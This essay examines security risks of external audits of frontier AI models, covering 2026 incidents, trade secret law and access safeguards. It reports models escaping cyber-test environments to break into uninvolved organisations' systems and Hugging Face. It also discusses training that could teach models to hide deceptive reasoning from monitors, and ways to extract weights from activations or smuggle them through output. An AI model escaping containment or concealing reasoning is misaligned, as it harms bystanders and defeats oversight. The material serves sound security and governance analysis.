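It emerged in July and August 2026 that models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run with outside partners and gained access to the systems of uninvolved organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three such incidents in tests involving Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open, and neither noticed until the review, although the earliest incident dated from April.

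Assembling transcripts to share with the auditor METR helped Anthropic find a fourth incident, from January, that its own review had missed.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic but had not told the models how they could use it. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

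These incidents harmed bystanders, but there is no sign that developers lost weights or secrets through them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that customers' systems were breached or their data leaked, and says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The incidents show that a tester's environment can be unsafe even when nobody is attacking it, particularly if the developer supplies a model with reduced safeguards. Responsibility was shared, but Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

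OpenAI responded in August by promising to review its rules for outside testing, but it did not set new requirements then. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, when it agrees to internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of partners on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside safety assessors, one of which is time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's security terms for suppliers already include cancelling credentials within one business day of a person's departure and auditing access at least quarterly. Evaluators may not count as suppliers, but the same terms would suit them.

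Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. Cyber tests should run without internet access by default, and the testing organisation should verify this before each evaluation. Prompts should state what is out of bounds, and a monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic adopted the same practices internally. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

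### Thefts and leaks at developers

Developers have had serious security failures that did not involve auditors. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the material as confidential documents on AI chip technology, which prosecutors said Ding took to build a start-up in China.

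Ding removed more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He was still working at Google in December 2023, eight months later. The case involved documents rather than model weights, but it shows how much an employee with ordinary access can remove over a long period.

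The first news of Anthropic's Mythos model came from details that the company itself had left in a publicly accessible database, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The later unauthorised use of Mythos is harder to classify, because the group got in partly through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. One member of the group worked there. The group reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a claim by Bloomberg's source that the group could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

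This is the strongest evidence so far that evaluators' access can give unauthorised people access to an unreleased model. But Anthropic had already offered Mythos to about 40 other organisations. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access and that a leak was inevitable. Anthropic had thus already accepted more exposure than a few auditors' logins would add, as developers do when they use cloud hosting or offer public access.

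OpenAI's most serious known failure took place on its own systems. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment during internal evaluations and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know its significance. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full activity came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

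Anthropic, too, had concluded by early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. A developer still cutting back its own staff's access has good reason to be careful about giving access to auditors, but its current security is a poor standard for judging theirs.

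| Incident | Where the failure occurred | What the intruder or model reached | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's theft, 2022–23 | Google's own staff | More than 2,000 pages of confidential material | About a year |
| METR's stolen key, March 2026 | An auditor's researcher | Public models | Three weeks |
| Use of Mythos, April 2026 | A contractor that evaluated models | A restricted model, without its weights | Still going on when Bloomberg reported it |
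| METR's exposed database, May 2026 | An auditor's public website | Probably nothing, though sensitive transcripts were exposed | Not published |
| Tests involving Irregular, 2026 | The set-up between developers and a partner | Systems of uninvolved organisations | Over three months before anyone noticed the earliest of the first three |
| OpenAI's escaped models, May to July 2026 | A developer's own research systems | Parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's infrastructure | 54 days from first internet access to the alert |

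The failures at auditors and contractors resemble the ones at developers. Most began with ordinary mistakes, such as a badly placed credential or an unchecked connection, and several went unnoticed for weeks. Nothing in the table suggests that auditors are unusually careless, but it doesn't show that they are safer than developers' employees, who are more numerous and have had deeper access for more years. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per person at a given level of access, which nobody has published.

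### No known theft of weights through an auditor

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through an auditor. The Mythos group used a model but is not known to have copied it. The 2023 LLaMA leak put weights on the internet, but the outside researchers who had copies were not auditing Meta's claims.

This clean record would mean little even if every audit had involved weights. Suppose that each audit has the same independent chance *p* of leading to a theft. The chance that *n* audits all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is

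*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Ten audits without a theft would rule out a theft risk above 26% per audit, with 95% confidence. Fifty would rule out a risk above 5.8%, and it would take about 300 to rule out a risk above 1%.

These figures also assume that every theft becomes public. If only one in five did, 50 apparently clean audits would be compatible with a risk of 29% per audit. The 29% shows how weak the evidence is and is not an estimate of the actual risk.

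The number of relevant audits is smaller still, because few auditors have held the weights or been able to reach them. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time. An auditor who can only send prompts and read the replies has no weights to lose, so even a hundred such audits without a theft would be almost no evidence that auditors could keep weights secure. For the same reason, developers can't cite past audits as evidence that auditors would lose weights.

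The record is more informative about keys and transcripts, which auditors do hold. Attackers have stolen one key from METR, and METR accidentally exposed some sensitive transcripts. But the number of known incidents depends on which auditors disclose them. METR described its two near-misses in detail, while an auditor that didn't disclose similar ones would appear to have had none. A developer that chose auditors by their number of known incidents would give them a reason to stop reporting incidents.

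## How an audit could reveal a developer's trade secrets

Even an honest auditor can leave knowing a developer's trade secrets without having copied anything, because much of what an auditor learns is short enough to remember. Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, requires getting a very large file out of a guarded system. A developer can limit what auditors see, but once an auditor has learned a secret, the developer depends mainly on the law and the auditor's discretion to protect it.

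### What counts as a trade secret

The U.S. Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016) gave owners of trade secrets the right to sue in federal court. The definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions:

1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
2. It has independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

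*Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) explains that protection differed markedly between European countries until 2016. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) set a common test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known components can qualify, so a training recipe made entirely of published techniques could be a trade secret if rivals don't know which ones the developer combined, or how.

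Neither law gives the owner a monopoly, so a rival may use the same method after discovering it independently or reverse engineering it.

### Why showing an auditor a secret does not end protection

A trade secret can be known to many people, as long as they are bound to keep it secret. A developer that shows an auditor its training code under a confidentiality agreement still has a trade secret, and the agreement is one of the reasonable steps the law requires to protect it. If the developer gave auditors access without such an agreement, a court might decide that it had not taken those steps.

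Under both laws, an auditor acts unlawfully by breaking a duty to keep a secret or a duty to limit its use. An auditor can therefore break the law by relying on one client's secret when advising another, even without telling anyone what it is. A rival can also be liable if it knew, or should have known, where the information came from.

Most frontier audits are voluntary, so an auditor's duties of confidentiality come from contracts. If a law requires the audit, the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive treats the auditor's acquisition of a trade secret as lawful, but leaves in place any duty of confidentiality the law imposes on the auditor.

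It is less clear whether evidence that a model is misaligned can be a trade secret. Under the Directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its release would harm a company's business interests, and releasing bad test results probably would. But the Directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest, and it requires courts to weigh the public interest before granting an order. A developer that trained a misaligned model by accident may not have done anything wrong in this sense, so an auditor could not safely rely on the exception.

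### What a court can repair after a leak

Under the Directive, a court can order a rival to stop using a stolen secret before the case is decided, and later order it to destroy documents, withdraw products and pay damages. In the United States, deliberate theft is also a crime. According to course materials from Seton Hall Law, an individual faces up to 10 years in prison, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the value of the stolen secret, whichever is greater.

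A court cannot make a rival's engineers forget a trade secret they have learned. The preamble to the EU Trade Secrets Directive accepts that once a secret is public, its owner cannot regain its earlier position. A court order against a company must even end if the information has become public through no fault of that company. Damages may not help much either, because a small nonprofit auditor could never pay what a frontier training method is worth.

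The developer would also have to find out about the leak and prove it. Rivals keep their training methods secret too, and two companies working on the same problem often arrive at similar answers. If a rival's next model improves suddenly, the developer can rarely tell whether the rival used a leaked idea or developed it independently.

### What frontier developers keep secret

An auditor may see more than the compute and training information that Anthropic calls commercially sensitive. When METR's staff worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, they also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount and the company's own use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

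| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Can an auditor remember it? | How long it is likely to stay valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Copy an improvement without paying for the failed experiments | Often, because the main idea may take a few sentences | Until rivals find it or something better |
| Compute use | Estimate the size, cost and timing of the next model | Yes, the main figures | Months |
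| Data mixtures | Copy the proportions of each kind of data and the way the developer filters it | The proportions, but not the data | Possibly several generations of models |
| Internal benchmark results | See how far ahead the developer is and which of its bets are paying off | Yes | Until the model is on sale and others can test it |
| Research plans | Start or drop projects in response | Yes | Until the developer publishes, releases or abandons the work |

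A model's weights may be the most valuable thing a developer owns, but nobody can memorise them. One terabyte holds about 330 million pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, while a description of a useful training method might fit on a single page.

### Auditors who later join a rival

An auditor who has spent months working at one developer is an attractive hire for another. Developers fear that embedded auditors could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

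Trade secret law covers what people remember as well as what they copy. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) notes that an owner can sue under the US Act over information that exists only in someone's memory. But people are entitled to use their general skills in a new job. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, distinguishes an employee's personal skills from memorised facts, which may be trade secrets. The European Union's Directive excludes ordinary experience and skills from its definition of a trade secret, and gives employers no grounds for restricting where people work.

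It can be hard to tell which side of that line a piece of knowledge falls on. Suppose an auditor sees that a developer spent six months on a technique that didn't work. A year later, the auditor is working for a rival, where a colleague proposes the same technique. The auditor advises against it, which saves the rival six months. The auditor may not know whether this advice broke a duty of confidence or simply came from the good judgement they had developed by then.

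A cooling-off period, during which an auditor agrees not to work for a rival, helps because secrets lose value over time. Assume that rivals are equally likely to discover a method in any given month, and take 12 months on average. The chance that it is still secret after *t* months is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/12),

which is 61% after six months, 37% after a year and 14% after two. A one-year wait would remove nearly two-thirds of the risk from a secret like that, but less from one that lasts longer.

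Cooling-off periods are hard to enforce in some places. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court cannot bar someone from taking a job, and it must base any conditions on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Developers could pay auditors to wait, but that would make the auditors more financially dependent on the companies they check. Long waits would also deter some of the few people qualified to do this work.

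### Auditors who serve several developers

An auditor with several clients can leak a secret without changing jobs, just by asking a question. Early in 2026, METR had access to four competing developers' internal models in a single month. Suppose an auditor in that position learns that one developer has found an unusual way to catch its models cheating on tests. If the auditor asks another developer whether it has tried the same thing, the second developer learns that the idea exists and that the auditor thinks it is worth asking about.

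The confidentiality policy described by METR (2026) covers some of these indirect leaks. Staff may compare developers using public information, but should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability. The policy's list of possible slips includes confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, since the listener could then work out the rest by elimination.

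Confidentiality rules work less well outside the office. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges uses this to argue that METR is not independent enough. The ties and shared workplace also give developers a reason to worry, because an auditor's staff could reveal trade secrets in casual conversation with a competitor's employees.

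Developers could forbid auditors from working at two companies at the same time, a measure that Reuters reported was under discussion. Applying the ban to whole organisations would make audits much less useful, because an auditor that has seen only one developer cannot tell whether that developer's practices are unusually weak. Using separate teams within one organisation would preserve some of its ability to compare developers, but would require more people. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so four such projects at once would take about ten full-time staff.

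Some transfer of knowledge between clients is desirable. An auditor who has seen a good monitoring system at one company should hold the next company to the same standard, and can usually do so without explaining how the first system works.

### Findings that let a rival infer a method

A published audit can reveal a trade secret even if no auditor leaks anything. Neither US nor EU law stops a rival from reading a report the developer has approved and inferring the secret from it.

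Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, often talks to researchers who study other companies' papers and risk reports for practical ideas. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she calls public documents the main way competitors learn about each other's work, because sharing details privately is so difficult socially and legally. But she finds that these documents usually contain too little detail to be as helpful as they could be.

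Even a small hint from an audit can save a rival a lot of money. Suppose a rival has 20 equally promising ideas for improving its training, only one of which works, and each costs $2 million to test. If it tests *N* ideas in random order, it needs (*N* + 1)/2 tests on average to find the right one, which is 10.5 tests, or $21 million. Now suppose an auditor mentions in one published sentence that a developer's gains came from changing how it scores the model's reasoning, and only four of the 20 ideas involve that. The rival then needs 2.5 tests on average, or $5 million, a saving of $16 million.

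Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods don't prevent a published audit report from revealing trade secrets. The developer has to review the report before publication and ask the auditors to remove some passages, delay them or make them less precise.

| Channel | Safeguards that help | What may still get through | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor joins a rival | Confidentiality agreements, cooling-off periods, limits on what each auditor sees | Knowledge of what failed, which is hard to distinguish from judgement | Fewer people willing to work as auditors |
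| An auditor serves several developers | Separate teams, codenames, limits on simultaneous work | Hints in questions and casual remarks | More staff needed, and less comparison between developers |
| A rival infers a method from a report | Redaction, delay, ranges instead of exact figures | The fact that something works | Readers can check less of the reasoning |

Developers could also have an employee watch auditors work, another measure that Reuters says was under discussion. This might discourage auditors from copying files or looking at unrelated projects, but they would still remember what they saw. It would probably also make staff speak less openly in interviews.

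### When the secret is the evidence

In many audits the secret has little to do with the finding, so the auditor can leave it out. Leaving it out is harder when the same fact is valuable to rivals and essential to judging the risk.

Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. At first the developer scores only the final answers. Then it starts scoring the chain of thought too, giving extra credit for short, confident reasoning. The model solves more problems at a lower cost, so the developer wants to keep the change secret.

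The same change might teach the model to leave out any reasoning that would lower its score. If the model considered deceiving its developer, it might not write that reasoning down, and monitors that read the chain of thought would miss it. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone would notice subversive reasoning has to know about the new scoring rule. The developer could not hide the method by describing only the rule's effect on safety, because that effect comes from what the developer chose to reward.

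The auditor could publish this finding at three levels of detail:

- **The conclusion:** the auditor is not confident that the developer's monitors would catch deceptive reasoning. Rivals learn almost nothing, but readers have to take the auditor's word for it.
- **The type of cause:** training rewards some features of the written reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Readers can assess the argument and other developers can check for the same problem, but rivals also learn where to look for the improvement.
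- **The full method:** the scoring rule, its settings and the measured gain. Other researchers can try to reproduce the result, and rivals can copy it.

Naming the type of cause seems the right level of detail for most public reports, provided the auditor has seen the full method. If the training change is dangerous, other developers need a warning they can act on, and a bare conclusion isn't enough. However, a warning that also mentions a large gain in capability could tempt a less careful company to try the change.

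Cotra would generally have auditors publish more. She argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor's conclusion is so far a scientific judgement that others should be able to dispute. If auditors publish only their conclusions, outsiders can't tell a thorough auditor from one who is too friendly to the company. She accepts that some redaction to protect intellectual property is unavoidable.

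The speed at which a company's models improve matters for safety, because AI that accelerates its own development could outpace the safeguards around it, but rivals would also like to know it. METR, for example, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

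Bot Mutiny reports that METR's best estimate of the acceleration, using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. With a range that wide, readers would want to see what else persuaded METR, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is another reason to want a second opinion on it.

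Confidential access still allowed readers to learn that a public statement by Anthropic had been too confident, without learning how the company trains its models. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

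The overlap does not always cause problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that Anthropic redacted nothing from their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they may have had fewer secrets to reveal.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have a strong case that even one leak could be expensive. A company that finds a new training method has to pay for the failed attempts too, and a rival that learns the method can avoid that expense. The rival would also catch up sooner, and in a market where customers can easily switch to the best model, a few months' lead may be worth more than the research cost. If leaks happened often, companies would have less reason to pay for the research.

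Less obviously, an audit could make a developer's staff less candid. Researchers who expect outsiders to read their messages may write less down, and may be slower to record a worrying result or admit a mistake. That would harm the developer's own safety work and leave auditors with less informative records, even if they had fuller access. Confidentiality agreements can't entirely prevent this, because staff may still fear what could happen. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect. Auditors can reduce it by not naming the people they interview. Some employees may also find it easier to raise a concern with an outsider than with their manager.

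The usual replies to the concern about lost investment, that auditors have a duty of confidence and that secrets don't last, are both partly right. The legal penalties for breaching that duty are serious, but they deter less when a leak is hard to prove. Secrets may be going out of date faster as progress speeds up, but faster progress also makes each month of lead more valuable. If METR's estimate is correct, a rival that gains six months now gains about as much progress as a year used to bring.

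A better reply is that developers already accept a similar risk when people who built their models leave to work for competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved there in 2024. Only the law and their own discretion stop departing staff from sharing what they know. Auditors are far fewer, and they usually know less about how to make a method work. However, an engineer may know only one part of the process, while an embedded auditor may see training, testing and internal use together. Developers also benefit from staff movement, because they hire from their rivals too.

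The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two developers had considered testing each other's models. This suggests that companies can manage some exposure to competitors when they want to, although testing a rival's model reveals much less than reading its training records.

### Whether faster rivals make AI more dangerous

Anthropic's claim that the redacted passages could speed up other developers is also a safety argument if faster rivals make AI more dangerous. The argument is plausible for some secrets. A developer with a six-month lead can use part of that time for testing and safeguards without falling behind. If a leak cuts the lead to three months, the developer will face more pressure to skip that work, and its rivals will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

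But a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety. There is some evidence that developers would. Anthropic's chief executive has called on companies to "pace the frontier", as White told the House of Commons committee, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. These steps are voluntary, though, and a company could instead use its lead to build a more capable model. The argument also assumes that the rival is less careful than the leader, but every developer can say this about the others, and not all of them can be right.

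Rivals could use a company's training recipe to develop AI faster, but a measurement of the company's rate of progress would mostly show them that such a rate is possible. The measurement might encourage them to spend more, but governments and other developers also need it to decide whether everyone should slow down. Withholding it for safety reasons could make a coordinated slowdown harder.

The trade-secret objection is weakest when the disclosure is confidential. Suppose that publishing a passage would save rivals three months, and that giving it in confidence to an auditor or a parliamentary committee carries a 2% chance of a leak. The expected gain to rivals is then 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 months, or about two days. A developer could still object if it had reason to think a leak was much more likely, but it would have to argue that directly. Anthropic did not make that argument in its letter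 refusing to give the House of Commons committee the full METR report.

Outsiders can't judge whether a redacted passage would speed up rivals, but an auditor who reads the original can. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

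## Ways to let auditors examine a model without copying it

Technical and physical safeguards limit what auditors, or thieves using their accounts, can take away, whereas confidentiality agreements govern what auditors may do with material they have seen. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such safeguards could allow deep access while the weights stayed on the developer's servers, with no greater risk of leaks than common practices already carry. But each safeguard makes some tests harder or impossible, and most require auditors to rely on tools the developer supplies.

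### Company laptops in company offices

Auditors can work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers. They bring questions, test prompts and sometimes their own software, and leave with notes and a draft report, which the developer usually reviews before publication. Working on site blocks attacks through an auditor's own laptop and avoids a second copy of the weights at the auditor's site. Casper and colleagues expect on-site work to be more flexible than a remote interface. An auditor who finds something odd can also ask the person who built it.

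Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the newest pilot of this kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to start six weeks of on-site work in early December 2026, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Its staff use OpenAI's devices but can run some of their own tools on the models. They can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

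OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other organisations in the same programme: Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

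METR's work at Anthropic is the only one of the three pilots below with published findings. Even in that pilot, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Pilot | Staff and length | What the auditors can examine | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; many transcripts | None yet |
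| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal deployment, within agreed limits | None yet |
| METR at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Internal data on performance, computing and staffing; staff surveys; about 15 interviews | An estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |

The main resource needed is skilled labour. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months if all six people work on it full-time, and METR's took about six person-months. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic either, but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

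Working on site does not guarantee auditors enough access to answer their questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. METR could estimate a rate of progress from internal data and interviews, but it is easier to estimate that from summaries than to determine whether training rewarded a model for subversion.

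On-site work also rules out surprise tests. A developer that owns the laptops can record every prompt an auditor types and could later train a model to do well on those prompts. Auditors also can't run one company's unreleased model side by side with another's, and they can't easily show a puzzling transcript to a colleague elsewhere.

### Interfaces that leave the weights in place

Auditors can work remotely through an interface. They send in an analysis program or a set of training examples, and the developer's servers run the program or train the model. The auditors get back activations, gradients, summary statistics or the altered model's answers. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a limited commercial example, in which customers changed the model's behaviour without receiving its weights.

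Such a service can show what a model would do if someone trained away its refusals, but only if the developer exempts the auditor from filters that reject harmful training examples. The altered model is more dangerous than the one on sale, so the developer should isolate it and delete it after the test. The developer also sees the training examples, so it is again hard to keep a test secret from the developer.

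The formula for a layer, *f*(*Wx* + *b*), shows how returned activations can give away weights. Suppose the interface returns both the input *x* and the sum before the function *f* is applied,

*z* = *Wx* + *b*.

If *x* contains *n* numbers, each number in *z* depends on *n* + 1 unknowns: *n* weights and one number from *b*. Each token of text supplies one more equation. With *n* = 16,000, an attacker needs 16,001 sufficiently varied tokens, or about 12,000 words, to solve for the whole layer. The same text passes through every layer, so an interface that returned *x* and *z* for every layer could reveal many layers at once. Rounding errors and more complicated designs would make a real attack harder.

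Casper and colleagues also argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent copying. Sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to be dangerous, while the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the model. Developers can reduce the risk by returning the result of an analysis instead of the raw numbers. For instance, an auditor who trains a classifier on activations mainly needs to know how often it was right.

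Alternatively, the developer can give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. Auditors write and debug their tests on the mock versions, then submit the finished tests for the developer to run on the real ones. The auditors get the results without handling the real model. This suits tests that auditors can specify in advance, but not exploratory work, in which an auditor notices something strange and follows it up. Every new idea requires another submission, and the strange behaviour may not occur in the mock model.

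Any interface excludes tests that its designers did not anticipate. When Casper and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how to build one that was comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for a rigorous audit. They suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and that an adjudicator should rule on the objections. Without an adjudicator, a developer could reject any inconvenient analysis by saying it might leak weights.

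### Secure hardware enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the machine's other software cannot read, even if the machine's owner controls that software. When a program starts in an enclave, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere checks the signature to learn which program is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, modern processors and some AI chips support remote attestation, which can prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on them.

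In an audit, the developer would load its encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor would load an encrypted test. Both would first inspect the testing program and agree on what it could output. Each would release a decryption key only after the chip attested that this exact program was running. The auditor would get the agreed results without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the test questions. The auditor could therefore use the same secret test on several developers' models, which is difficult on company laptops.

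Companies already use attestation for other purposes. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, in which a server receives its credentials only after passing an attestation check. It also mentions a scheme that Anthropic published in June 2025 with Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

Enclaves are unsuitable for open-ended investigation, because both sides have to approve the program and its outputs beforehand. An auditor who wants to read one unexpected transcript has to negotiate a new program. Anyone relying on an enclave also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical possession of the machine. Researchers have extracted secrets from some enclaves by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. In a developer's data centre, the developer could do this but the auditor could not, so an enclave protects the weights from the auditor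 better than it protects the test from the developer. Moving the machine to neutral premises would remove the developer's advantage, but it would also put a copy of the weights at another site.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also cap how fast data leaves its systems, or just the part where auditors work. The minimum time to copy a model is its size divided by the permitted rate. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes.

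| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| The weights compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 1.6 years |
| Activations from every layer for 750 words of text | 3.2 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| A written description of a training method | 20 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |

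The row on activations assumes 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. At the lower rate, auditors could not export activations in bulk and would have to analyse them on the developer's servers. They could still export text easily, because someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes per second, and the lower rate is some 400 times faster than that.

The cap has to cover all the auditors' accounts together. If 50 accounts could each send 10 kilobytes per second, an attacker who controlled all of them could copy the full weights in 46 days. A shared cap also slows the attack that reconstructs weights from activations, because the activations an attacker needs take up at least about as much space as the weights they reveal.

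Anthropic already limits uploads for this reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They note that the company can't easily limit the output of the servers that answer customers, which produce roughly a terabyte of tokens a day, or nearly 12 megabytes per second. A thief could send out 2 terabytes of weights in two days by replacing all of that output, or in 200 days by replacing only 1% of it.

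One proposed way to detect weights smuggled out in a model's output is to check how each word was chosen. A model picks each word partly at random, using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker who knows the seed can repeat the calculation and see whether the model would have produced that word. Smuggled pieces of the weights would almost never match. An auditor's workspace is easier to protect because it serves no customers, so a developer can set a low limit on how much data leaves it.

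A strict cap on data transfer can largely protect a model's weights from theft, but it hardly protects training methods, which need other safeguards. To delay the transfer of a 20-kilobyte description of a method by a single day, a developer would have to limit the connection to about one character every four seconds, which is too slow for the auditor to work. Even that limit would not stop someone from remembering the method.

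### Trusting tools that the developer supplies

In any arrangement where only the developer holds the weights, the auditor sees only what the developer's tools display. A tool labelled with one model's name could send prompts to another, perhaps one with more safety training, and a log viewer could leave out the worst entries.

A developer can give evaluators answers from a different model without intending to deceive them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. Claude Code, a tool that some evaluators were using, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's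 answers. Through Anthropic's programming interface, the same prompts produced a refusal, so results could depend on which tool the evaluator had chosen.

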